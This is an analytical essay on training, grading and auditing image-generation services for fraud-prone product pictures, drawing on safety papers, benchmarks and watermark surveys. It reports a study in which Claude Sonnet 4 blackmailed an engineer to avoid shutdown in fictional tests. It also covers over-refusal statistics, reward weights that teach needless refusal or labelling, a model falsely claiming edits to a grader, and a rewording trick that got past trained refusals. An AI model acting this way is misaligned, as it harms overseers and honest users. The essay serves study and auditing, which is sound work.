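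The training material also needs plenty of pairs in which the response stays the same, or the model might learn that every small change matters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the OpenAI paper whose intent labels came from prompts alone, gives an example of this failure. Two prompts asked for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

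### Which part learns what

No single part of the service can learn the whole rule. The language model can do the most because it receives the conversation and the operator's instructions. It can ask whether the seller has a real photo, tell the generator to leave the robe's label blank, and explain the change. It can also write a visible label for ordinary software to print on the picture.

The safety monitor can block a request or a finished picture. If the generator puts the chain's name on the robe despite its instructions, the monitor can block the picture. But the supplier then gets no picture, so blocking works best as a backup. The monitor also needs training on the same pairs as the language model. Otherwise it might block a robe with a blank label because the chain's name appears in the conversation.

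The generator can learn to avoid some content. For example, photographs of real car seats may show certification marks, so a generator trained on them might add a mark that nobody requested. Further training could make this rarer.

Provenance marks need no training on the rule. Software attaches the signed metadata and runs the watermark encoder on every picture.

How often a prompt leads to a safe picture rather than a block can vary a lot by subject. In OpenAI's tests of Sunburst, where every prompt was meant to produce a forbidden picture, 90.4% of the political prompts led to a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, 10.4% led to a safe picture and 89.1% were blocked. For product pictures, mostly safe pictures and few blocks would be much better, because the requester still gets something to use.

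### Examples and preferences

Training usually starts with supervised examples. The developer shows the language model a request and a good response, then adjusts the model to make that response more likely.

OpenAI generates many of its training examples with another model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that the company gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant written policy, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but removes the policy from the request so that the trained model has to apply it without seeing it. A developer could use the same method to teach a model the rule for imaginary products.

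Supervised examples show what a good response looks like, but not which of two flawed responses is worse. Preference training supplies this information. People or another model compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A common way to turn the choices into scores is to assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, it is about 88%. The developer can train a reward model to predict these scores, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

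Drawing the kettle should rank above asking what the image is for when the request states no purpose, and a studio rendering should rank above a convincing snapshot for the shop listing. People comparing the pictures need to read the rule first, because otherwise they may well choose the snapshot, which is closer to what the requester wanted.

Researchers adapted these methods to image generators in about 2023. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some at each step until a picture appears. Early methods such as DDPO and DPOK scored the finished picture for qualities like beauty or how well it matched the request. Han and Lee object in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong.

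The paper's own method leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small network to steer it. Every few steps, the system estimates what the finished picture will look like and how likely it is to be sexual or violent. The small network then decides how strongly to push the picture away from that content. It gains reward for lowering the estimated risk and loses reward for pushing hard or moving far from the original picture. The system also scores the finished picture for beauty, safety and how well it matches the request.

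*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trains the generator itself. The method shifts an unsafe prompt towards a safe alternative before scoring the picture, which rewards the generator for drawing the safe version. For the robe, the equivalent would be to prompt for the chain's name but score the picture against a prompt for a blank label.

Han and Lee's method deals with content visible in the picture. With a suitable detector, it might also work for brand names and certification marks, but the plain kettle has nothing for a detector to find.

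### Safe completions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be another model that reads the written rule. OpenAI used this approach for "safe completions", which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier refusal training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

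The grader gives each response a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response that severely violates the policy gets a safety score of zero, so it receives no reward however helpful it is. A milder violation reduces the reward. A response can be helpful by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a good alternative.

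In an invented example, the robe with the real chain's name scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. The robe with a blank label scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.8, so training would favour the blank label.

OpenAI designed the method largely for dual-use requests. Under its older policy on wrongdoing, models had to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for instructions. Under the new one, they must consider whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is close to a test of uplift. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed guidance. If the user clearly states harmful intent, the model should refuse even the overview.

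To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. It gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and graded four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of bare refusals.

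Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but the two models differed in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe responses were less harmful too. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

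In the matched comparison, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, which would probably include fraud. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were mostly minor. More recent work has continued in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps a model's refusals but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

OpenAI's experiments were all on text, and only part of the method suits images. Grading the response instead of guessing the user's intent suits them well, because a response policy has to treat the designer and the fraudster alike. Leaving out detail suits them less well, because a vague picture of a kettle is less useful to the designer and might still fool a shopper, whereas a text answer about car theft generally becomes safer as it becomes vaguer. An image model has to leave out particular things instead, such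 as the chain's name or the flash glare.

The grader also receives only the request and the response, so it has to give the kettle picture the same safety score no matter who requested it.

### A reward for product pictures

OpenAI's formula doesn't separately count unnecessary questions or labels, which are common ways for an image service to annoy honest people. A simple reward for this case would be

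R = usefulness − α × harm − β × question − γ × label

Usefulness runs from 0 to 1. Harm, also from 0 to 1, is the grader's estimate of the average harm from giving this response to everyone who sends the request. "Question" is 1 if the model asks something the rule doesn't call for, and 0 otherwise. "Label" is 1 if the model adds a label that the rule doesn't call for and the requester can't switch off, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ.

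Suppose β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1. For the bare kettle, suppose the harm is 0.02 and a fixed label prevents a fifth of it. The table shows the reward for four responses at three values of α. All the figures are invented.

| Response to the bare kettle | Usefulness | Harm | α = 10 | α = 40 | α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw it, with a label that can be switched off | 1 | 0.020 | **0.80** | 0.20 | −0.20 |
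| Draw it with a fixed label | 1 | 0.016 | 0.74 | **0.26** | −0.06 |
| Ask what it is for, then draw it | 1 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.00** |

When the weight on harm, α, is 10, the model learns to draw the kettle. Between 25 and about 56, it learns to put a fixed label on every such picture. Above that, it learns to refuse them all, even though nobody told it that kettles were forbidden. A very low weight is also a problem, because the model can learn to draw real names. If the robe with the real name has a usefulness of 1 and a harm of 0.3, and the blank-label version has a usefulness of 0.8 and a harm of 0.02, the model learns to draw the real name whenever α is below about 0.7.

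The other weights can also be set badly. If γ is zero, a fixed label carries no penalty and always prevents a little harm, so the model labels everything at any α that doesn't make it refuse. A low β is dangerous if the grader takes requesters' claims at face value. Suppose the grader halves its estimate of the harm when a requester says "it's for a mock-up". With α at 10 and β at 0.05, asking first scores 0.85 and drawing straight away scores 0.80. The model would learn to question every requester, even though the answers would not reduce the actual harm.

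A developer can reduce these errors by having the grader check each part of the rule separately, much as OpenAI's earlier Rule-Based Rewards method did. A grader can answer "Is there a real brand name on the product?" more consistently than "Is this picture harmful?" The grader also has to look at the finished picture, because otherwise the model could score well by falsely telling the requester that it had removed a name.

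### Requests unlike the training examples

People will ask for things that the training material doesn't cover, such as the holiday cottage. The best evidence on how well training carries over to such cases comes from language models.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its shutdown. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The result was worse when they chose the transcripts with a reward model trained on human preferences, and they attribute this to the reward model's poor judgement in these situations.

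Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then got the same improvement with a dataset 28 times smaller, in which the assistant advised users who faced a dilemma rather than facing one itself. The model trained on this advice also did best on a separate, broader audit.

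The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

For product pictures, similar material might include a conversation that needs no pictures. A shop owner whose kettles arrive next month asks whether it's all right to use an AI snapshot until then, and the model explains what shoppers would think the snapshot proves.

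But a rule about product pictures is much narrower than a tendency to blackmail people. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model should therefore learn much of the policy from the pairs of requests, with the reasons and advice helping in unusual cases. Kutasov and colleagues also found that teaching principles and showing good behaviour worked best together.

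Explaining the reasons for the policy can also make clear what the examples are meant to teach. A model that sees a hundred robes with blank labels might conclude that the aim is to protect shoppers, or to protect trademark owners. Only the first aim applies to a fake snapshot that shows no brand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their earlier training documents had discussed.

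OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But on realistic tests in which the model acted as an agent, it did no better overall than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents or one trained on stories of AI systems behaving badly. The result doesn't directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because the documents described fictional scenarios rather than explaining a particular policy, and OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate their effect. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect much from stories about honest image models alone.

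Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios has done better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvements persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Even so, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov both work at Anthropic, and Lindsey was writing seven months later. Both can be right if most training methods generalise poorly and a few generalise well, but a developer can't assume that its own method is one of the few.

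These findings are most relevant to the language model in an image service, since it makes most of the choices under the rule. There is less evidence about image generators. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that its training carried over well to unfamiliar prompts, but that training was meant to reduce inappropriate content rather than fake products.

### The requester's true purpose

No training method can teach a model to recognise fraudsters from requests that are identical. Suppose a developer somehow knew the true purpose of everyone who sent the bare kettle request, and 1% were planning fraud. It could train a model to output p, the probability that the sender is a fraudster. With a standard training penalty, the average would be

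−[0.01 ln p + 0.99 ln(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p is 0.01. Even with perfect data, the model would learn only the base rate for those words and give every sender the same score.

Real data would be much worse, because a developer usually learns someone's purpose only if the fraud is discovered. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requesters are fraudsters and the developer catches five. If it labels everyone else honest, the training data will mislabel 95 fraudsters, and the model will learn a base rate of 0.05% instead of 1%. The model will also learn what the five had in common, which may not be true of the other 95.

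People paid to judge a request's purpose from its wording can only guess, so a model trained on their labels would learn their suspicions. If staff wrote requests while pretending to be fraudsters, the model would learn how staff imagine fraudsters write.

The harm scores in the reward have the same weakness. The kettle's score of 0.02 reflects somebody's guess about the base rate, the uplift and the losses, and training makes the model act on that guess even if it is wrong.

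## Auditing whether the policy works

A trained image service can still fail because its rule rests on wrong guesses about fraud or because the service doesn't follow the rule. Auditors have to tell these failures apart, so they need to answer four questions separately.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the service follow its rule? | The share of test requests that get a response the written rule forbids |
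| Does it turn away honest people? | The share of harmless requests that end without a usable picture, with needless questions and fixed labels counted separately |
| Do its marks and labels survive in use? | The share of pictures whose mark a detector can still read, and whose label a shopper can still see, after a real marketplace has processed them |
| Does fraud fall? | The change in losses from fake product listings, compared with what would have happened under the old policy |

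A service can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it refused every request for a product picture, it would never put a real chain's name on a robe, but designers would have to go elsewhere. It could also follow its rule perfectly while fraudsters kept using photographs stolen from real shops.

### The figures in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's published tests mostly measure compliance with the rule. For its Images 2.5 card, OpenAI wrote adversarial prompts, requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. It tested Sunburst, the older Images 2.0 and the faster Flare model on them, and an automated evaluation counted how often a forbidden picture would have reached the user.

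In the wrongdoing category, where shopping fraud would presumably fall, this happened in 2.86% of tests of Sunburst and 3.27% of tests of Flare, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. Across all categories, both new models did better than the old one, at 1.09% and 1.41% against 1.64%. OpenAI says the minor declines in performance are not statistically significant.

That is true but not very reassuring. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the wrongdoing category contained. All nine percentages it gives for the category fit a set of 245, with seven failures for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0. This is an inference from the rounding, and a multiple of 245 would also fit. If the set has 245 prompts, Sunburst and Images 2.0 differ by one failure. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.4% to 5.8% for Sunburst and 1.1% to 5.2% for Images 2.0, so Sunburst, the new model, could easily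 be the safer of the two.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits models that have received the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one model succeeded and the other failed, and measures whether they split between the models more unevenly than coin tosses would. If Sunburst had failed on five prompts where Images 2.0 succeeded, and Images 2.0 had failed on none where Sunburst succeeded, the result would not have been significant, because five tosses all land the same way one time in 16. Six such prompts would have been enough, since the chance is then one in 32. But Images 2.0 failed on six prompts, so the test was too small to show that Sunburst was worse unless Sunburst failed on at least 12, twice as many.

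The card has other limits, most of which OpenAI lists. The automated labels may contain errors, and the results apply only to this set of prompts and these versions of the model and safeguards. The prompts also don't show how often people make such requests. OpenAI made about 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so around three could look significant by chance.

Results from different system cards are hard to compare. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, published in April, describes a test with 3,112 adversarial prompts. A grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was used. The model drew 685 forbidden pictures and the safeguards caught 658 of them, so 27, or 0.9% of the 3,112, would have reached the user. In September, OpenAI put the figure for the same model at 1.64%. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed in between.

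The April card also shows that the choice of measure affects how safe a mode looks. About 0.8% of attempts in thinking mode would have put a forbidden picture in front of the user, almost the same as in standard mode. The safeguards caught a smaller share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode (87.5%, compared with 96.1%), but there were far fewer to catch because OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn a bad request into a safe picture. An auditor should therefore count the forbidden pictures that reach the user, and use the other figures to work out which layer failed.

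Neither card reports fraud separately or measures over-refusal, though OpenAI (2025) measured over-refusal alongside safety for its earlier 4o image model. OpenAI's card for Images 2.6 is worth checking for both a separate fraud result and a measure of over-refusal.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of over-refusal for image models. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 1,785 harmful prompts, in nine categories.

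The researchers started with harmless questions that tend to make language models refuse. The model Gemini 2.0 Flash turned these into requests for pictures and removed any that had become harmful. For the violence and discrimination categories, it wrote the prompts from scratch. People then checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with Gemini on more than 92% of those it had labeled harmless. The researchers sent each prompt eight times to an open model called Chameleon and kept the ones it often refused. To make the harmful set, they had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts as harmful ones.

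All five models compared were released by 2024, so the scores are old, but the pattern is still useful. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused only 2% of the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 19.5% of the harmful ones. DALL-E 3, used through ChatGPT, refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 82.5% of the harmful ones. Across models and categories, safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

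But one model can be safer than another and also refuse fewer harmless prompts. The same DALL-E 3 model, used through OpenAI's developer interface, refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 67.4% of the harmful ones, while Google's Imagen 3 refused 29.1% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 57.5% of the harmful ones.

Some refusals did not seem to depend on whether the prompt was harmful. In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues report that it refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a realistic picture of smugglers planning such routes in a warehouse. An auditor who tested only the harmful prompts would have missed the refusals of harmless ones.

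None of the nine categories covers commercial fraud. Illegal activities and copyright come closest, and the robe with a retailer's name might loosely fit under copyright. More importantly, Cheng and colleagues left out innocent-sounding prompts written to get harmful pictures, so the test doesn't cover a fraudster's request for the plain kettle. They also chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so ChatGPT's 51.7% refusal rate doesn't measure how often it turns away honest users.

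Their method would still be useful for auditing product pictures. They showed that one can adapt the test to a different policy by changing the instructions to the model that writes the prompts. An auditor could use this method to write several hundred harmless requests that sound like fraud, such as "a fake photo of my product" or "a kettle that doesn't exist, as real as possible".

More recent results suggest that over-refusal still varies widely between services. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one for a picture of Bangladesh's social environment toward women.

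### Forged documents and imaginary products

In spring 2026, a week after OpenAI released Images 2.0, a reporter used it to make more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort, according to The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026). Most were documents and screenshots, including opioid prescriptions, passports, receipts and bank alerts. OpenAI replied that it wants to give users as much creative freedom as possible while enforcing its policies, which forbid fraud. Google's models also made fake material for the reporter, and Google said its tools "continually get better" at enforcing its rules.

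This proves that the safeguards let such pictures through. The article doesn't include the number of requests the models refused, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 prompts for pictures that would help somebody do harm, even if nothing in the picture looked violent or sexual. The prompts cover ten subject areas, including financial fraud and forged credentials. Eleven image generators refused 2.45% of the prompts on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but nearly 95% of the pictures it did produce scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request. These figures cover all ten areas, so the refusal rate for fraud alone could be higher or lower.

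OpenAI reported in April that 99.1% of its own adversarial prompts ended safely. The two results are compatible because OpenAI tested for breaches of its policy, while Zhu and colleagues tested for usefulness to someone planning harm. But the difference shows why people other than the developer should also write tests.

Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of the prompts in FVH-Bench, but it returned no picture for a far larger share of requests in the stereotype test. A service can therefore be too cautious about one subject and too permissive about another, and neither problem would be visible in a single overall refusal rate.

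Forged documents are much easier to judge than imaginary products. Only Chase can issue a genuine Chase wire confirmation, so a judge knows that any new one from an image model is false. The honest uses are also fairly narrow, and a film's art department can usually work with a made-up bank. But any company can make a kettle, and an honest designer wants a picture of one that nobody makes. Five reviewers checked that each prompt in FVH-Bench had a clear harmful objective, which a request for such a picture lacks.

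The car seat is the closest of the six test requests to a forged document, because its certification mark has a real issuer. The robe with the retailer's name comes next. Auditors can count failures on both with little disagreement. For the bare kettle, the main failure they can count is a needless refusal.

### How many generators add marks

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked 50 widely used image generators for marks and labels. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "A PhD student" and one that was clearly a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they read the documentation, inspected any open code and ran every public detector they could find on the files.

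They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. The share depended heavily on who ran the service.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a mark in at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Services built on another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Open models on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Services that don't name the model they use | 15 | 3 |

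Twelve of the 50 systems used metadata, which a screenshot removes. Only nine put a visible label on the picture, and users could remove it in five of those by ticking a box or paying.

The survey counted systems rather than pictures, so it doesn't show that 62% of AI pictures had no mark. A few large companies make a huge number of pictures, and most of those companies added marks. But a fraudster can choose any of the 50 systems. The survey may also slightly undercount the systems that add marks, because Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't detect a watermark whose owner kept the detector private. They surveyed the systems before the European marking duty applied, so they weren't measuring compliance with it.

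After the new duties began in August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 providers for detectors and ran 243 tests. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images made by its own generator. The Atlantic's reporter had found Google's detector quite effective on Google's pictures, so the problem may be worse at other companies.

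The law leaves much of this testing to the companies. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require independent audits of marks or a common test across vendors. The voluntary code of practice asks for more, including tests against ordinary processing and deliberate attacks, detectors that work across companies by February 2, 2027, and digitally signed detection results that people can download (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026). An auditor could keep those signed results as evidence of what a detector found.

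### An audit for imaginary products

Auditors can test a model with the same kind of request pairs used to train it, if the products and wording are new. The table shows one possible set, which starts with ten products, such as a kettle, a lamp and a tent.

| What the auditor varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Style | Studio photograph, phone snapshot |
| Stated purpose | None, a design pitch, a shop listing |
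| Name on the product | Invented brand, famous chain, small real shop |
| Language | Fluent English, second-language English, Spanish, Mandarin |
| Access | The public app, the API with no instructions, a design tool, a marketplace's listing tool |

All combinations of these make 2,880 requests. Running each three times would give the auditor 8,640 responses. If two judges each spent 30 seconds on every response, they would need 144 hours in total, which is manageable for a company that makes billions of images.

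The access routes matter because one company can run the same model with different safeguards. DALL-E 3 refused far more harmless prompts in ChatGPT than through the API. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that requests to a newer model succeed in ChatGPT but fail through the API. That is only one user's account, but it would be easy to check.

The wording of test requests matters at least as much. In a safety experiment, *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained several copies of a model to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The copies refused most requests that used the word "feet", but when requests called feet "secondary balance units", all but one copy drew every picture. Refusal rates also varied between copies trained the same way. A test request for a robe should therefore sometimes describe a chain's logo instead of naming the chain, and the auditor should repeat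 the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

Running the same request repeatedly shows how much responses vary by chance. A request for an image of a kettle should get the same response whether it gives no purpose or says the image is for a pitch. If the service responds differently to these two requests 5% of the time, but two runs of the request with no purpose also differ 4% of the time, most of the 5% is noise rather than evidence of a broken rule.

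Human judges should answer narrow questions. Does a real brand name appear on the product? Does anything on the car seat look like a certification mark? Would a shopper think this was an owner's snapshot of their own kettle? The judges shouldn't know the stated purpose or the access route when they look at the picture, because a purpose like "for my shop" could make an ordinary kettle seem suspicious. Afterwards, they can read the message to the requester and check that it describes any change accurately.

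An AI grader could do much of the scoring. Zhu and colleagues compared the average scores of three AI graders with human ratings of 300 pictures and found rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. Those pictures came from prompts with plainly harmful aims, so the auditor would have to check the graders again on pictures of products such as kettles and robes. An AI grader might also miss the name of a small shop for the same reason the image model does, so the graders need a list of the names in the test.

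Requests invented by an auditor are a weak test of over-refusal because real people write in ways the auditor wouldn't think of. A better test would be to recruit perhaps 200 designers and small sellers, let them use the service for their own work for a month, and ask them to report every refusal, needless question and unwanted change. Some of them should write in a second language.

To test the marks, the auditor needs to put pictures through real marketplaces. Publishing listings for products that don't exist would deceive shoppers, so the auditor should use draft listings, with the marketplace's permission, or sell a kettle it actually has. It would upload 300 marked pictures, download the versions a shopper would see and scan them for the marks. It should also check the preview on a phone, where a label in the corner may be too small to read.

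A picture can carry a label that viewers don't understand. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that independent evaluations cover how many pictures carry labels, whether viewers understand them, and the means of appeal. For the kettle, the auditor could show several hundred people a listing for ten seconds and then ask whether the seller has the product. Appeals matter when a marketplace wrongly labels a seller's genuine photograph as AI-generated.

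### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose an auditor asks for 300 different car seats with a certification mark, and the service leaves the mark off every time. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 correct responses in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore rule out rates much above 1% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the highest rate that a clean result leaves possible. Zhu and colleagues tested several detectors on 200 harmless pictures and saw no false alarms from most of them, which by this shortcut still allows a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

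People make 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's models, so a 1% failure rate across all of them would mean 40 million failures a week. The same rate among photoreal imaginary products alone would mean 40,000, using the earlier guess that they make up one image in a thousand. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit for product pictures from 40,000 a week to 40, the auditor would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

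Repeating a request provides less information than testing a new one. If a service leaves the mark off a particular car seat once, it will probably do so again. When each of 100 requests runs three times and the correlation between runs is 0.5, the 300 results carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, so the limit is 2% instead of 1%. The large test above has the same problem, because its 8,640 responses involve only ten products.

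An outside test can therefore find common failures, but it can't rule out rare ones. To look for those, the developer should also sample its real traffic. For example, a monitor could flag all the finished pictures that seem to contain a certification mark, and people could check a random sample of them each week. They would also have to check some of the pictures the monitor didn't flag, to find out what it misses.

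### Tracing pictures from scam listings

Testing a model's outputs can't measure fraud, because a fraudster and a designer can get the same policy-compliant picture of a kettle. To find out whether fraud falls, an auditor has to start with known fraud cases and trace the images used in them back to the model.

Marketplaces, card companies and consumer organisations could supply listings they have confirmed as scams, for instance because many buyers paid and received nothing. The auditor would scan the original uploads for marks and note which generator each mark points to. The developer's records could then show whether the scams came from bare requests, phone snapshots or requests with real brand names, which the developer needs to know to improve the rule.

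A match wouldn't prove that the account's owner was the fraudster, because the fraudster may have copied the image of the kettle from a designer's website. Delbianco and colleagues similarly point out that a positive result for marked text doesn't show who submitted, edited or endorsed it.

Scanning for every mark is difficult because false alarms add up across detectors. In September 2026, C2PA's list of methods for linking a file to its provenance record included 44 watermarks and nine kinds of fingerprint, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). If an auditor ran 44 watermark detectors, each with an independent false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 4.3% of unmarked photographs would trigger at least one. The auditor would need stricter thresholds or a second check.

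Tracing also makes careful developers look bad. Suppose two generators each supply the pictures for 100 scams. A detector can read the generator's mark in 90 of the first one's scams and ten of the second's, so the first seems to cause nine times as much fraud. Dividing each count by the share of marks that survive would correct this, but a test with ordinary sellers would overestimate that share because fraudsters remove marks on purpose. Pictures from generators that add no mark don't appear in the count.

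The same bias can make a useless policy look successful. Suppose a developer starts refusing to generate phone snapshots for shop listings.

| Confirmed scam listings | Quarter before | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| With this developer's mark | 200 | 80 |
| With no readable mark from this developer | 800 | 920 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Scams with the developer's mark fell by 60%, but shoppers lost as much as before, assuming the average loss stayed the same. The fraudsters may have switched to another generator or learned to remove the mark. An auditor measuring fraud therefore has to count scams both with and without the mark.

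Changes in total fraud need a comparison, because fraud rises before Christmas and falls afterwards whatever image companies do. The developer could apply a new rule to clothing in one quarter and to kitchen goods in the next. If scams fell by 30% in clothing and by 10% in kitchen goods during the first quarter, the rule might account for the difference of 20 percentage points. But if fraudsters switched from clothing to kitchen goods, the comparison would make the rule look more effective than it was.

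The auditor would miss small effects. With about 1,000 scams in each quarter, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 90, or 9%. The auditor therefore couldn't detect the effect of an invisible mark that prevented 2.5% of the harm, as in the earlier example, unless marketplaces pooled their records.

Confirmed scams also include only those that somebody noticed and reported. If a marketplace starts scanning for marks, it will catch more marked scams, and the count will rise even if fraud doesn't. An auditor could avoid this by buying from a random sample of new listings and recording what arrives, but if 1% of them are scams, 500 purchases would find only about five.

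National scam totals can't replace an audit of the policy. According to The Atlantic, the FBI's latest report on internet crime was its first with a section on AI scams, which the FBI says cost Americans nearly $1 billion in a year. That figure covers all kinds of AI scams, so a fall in fake listings for kettles, for example, would hardly change it.

### What an auditor needs to see

An outsider with an ordinary account can do part of this work, as Rijsbosch and The Atlantic's reporter did. The larger test needs the developer's help, because thousands of requests for robes with real brand names would look like preparation for fraud, and the developer might ban the account halfway through. The developer should agree in advance not to punish the auditor for the test, but it shouldn't know which accounts the auditor uses, or it could treat them with special care. A small compliance team could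 hold the list of accounts and keep it from the people who run the model.

The auditor also needs to know which version of the model and safeguards handled each request, since an update during the test would mix results from two systems. It should write down what counts as a failure before testing starts, so that the developer can't argue after each bad result that the rule doesn't cover it.

Users' real requests are the most useful evidence, but also the most private. A request for a new kettle may reveal a product that a company hopes to launch next year. Auditors could read a random sample on the model developer's premises, with names and account details removed, and take away only counts. This wouldn't protect a designer whose product is recognisable from the picture, so the auditors would also have to sign confidentiality agreements and stay out of businesses that compete with the designers.

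If a marketplace can run the developer's detector on its own computers, it has to send the developer only the pictures from confirmed scams. The developer can then trace those pictures to the accounts that made them and tell the auditor, without naming anyone, how many of the accounts were new, how many had made pictures for several scams, and what kinds of requests they had sent.

Publishing the results shouldn't expose anybody either, if the auditor gives totals. OpenAI gave raw counts for Images 2.0 in April but only percentages for Images 2.5 in September. A reader who knows that seven of 245 requests failed can work out how uncertain the result is, which is impossible from "2.86%" alone.
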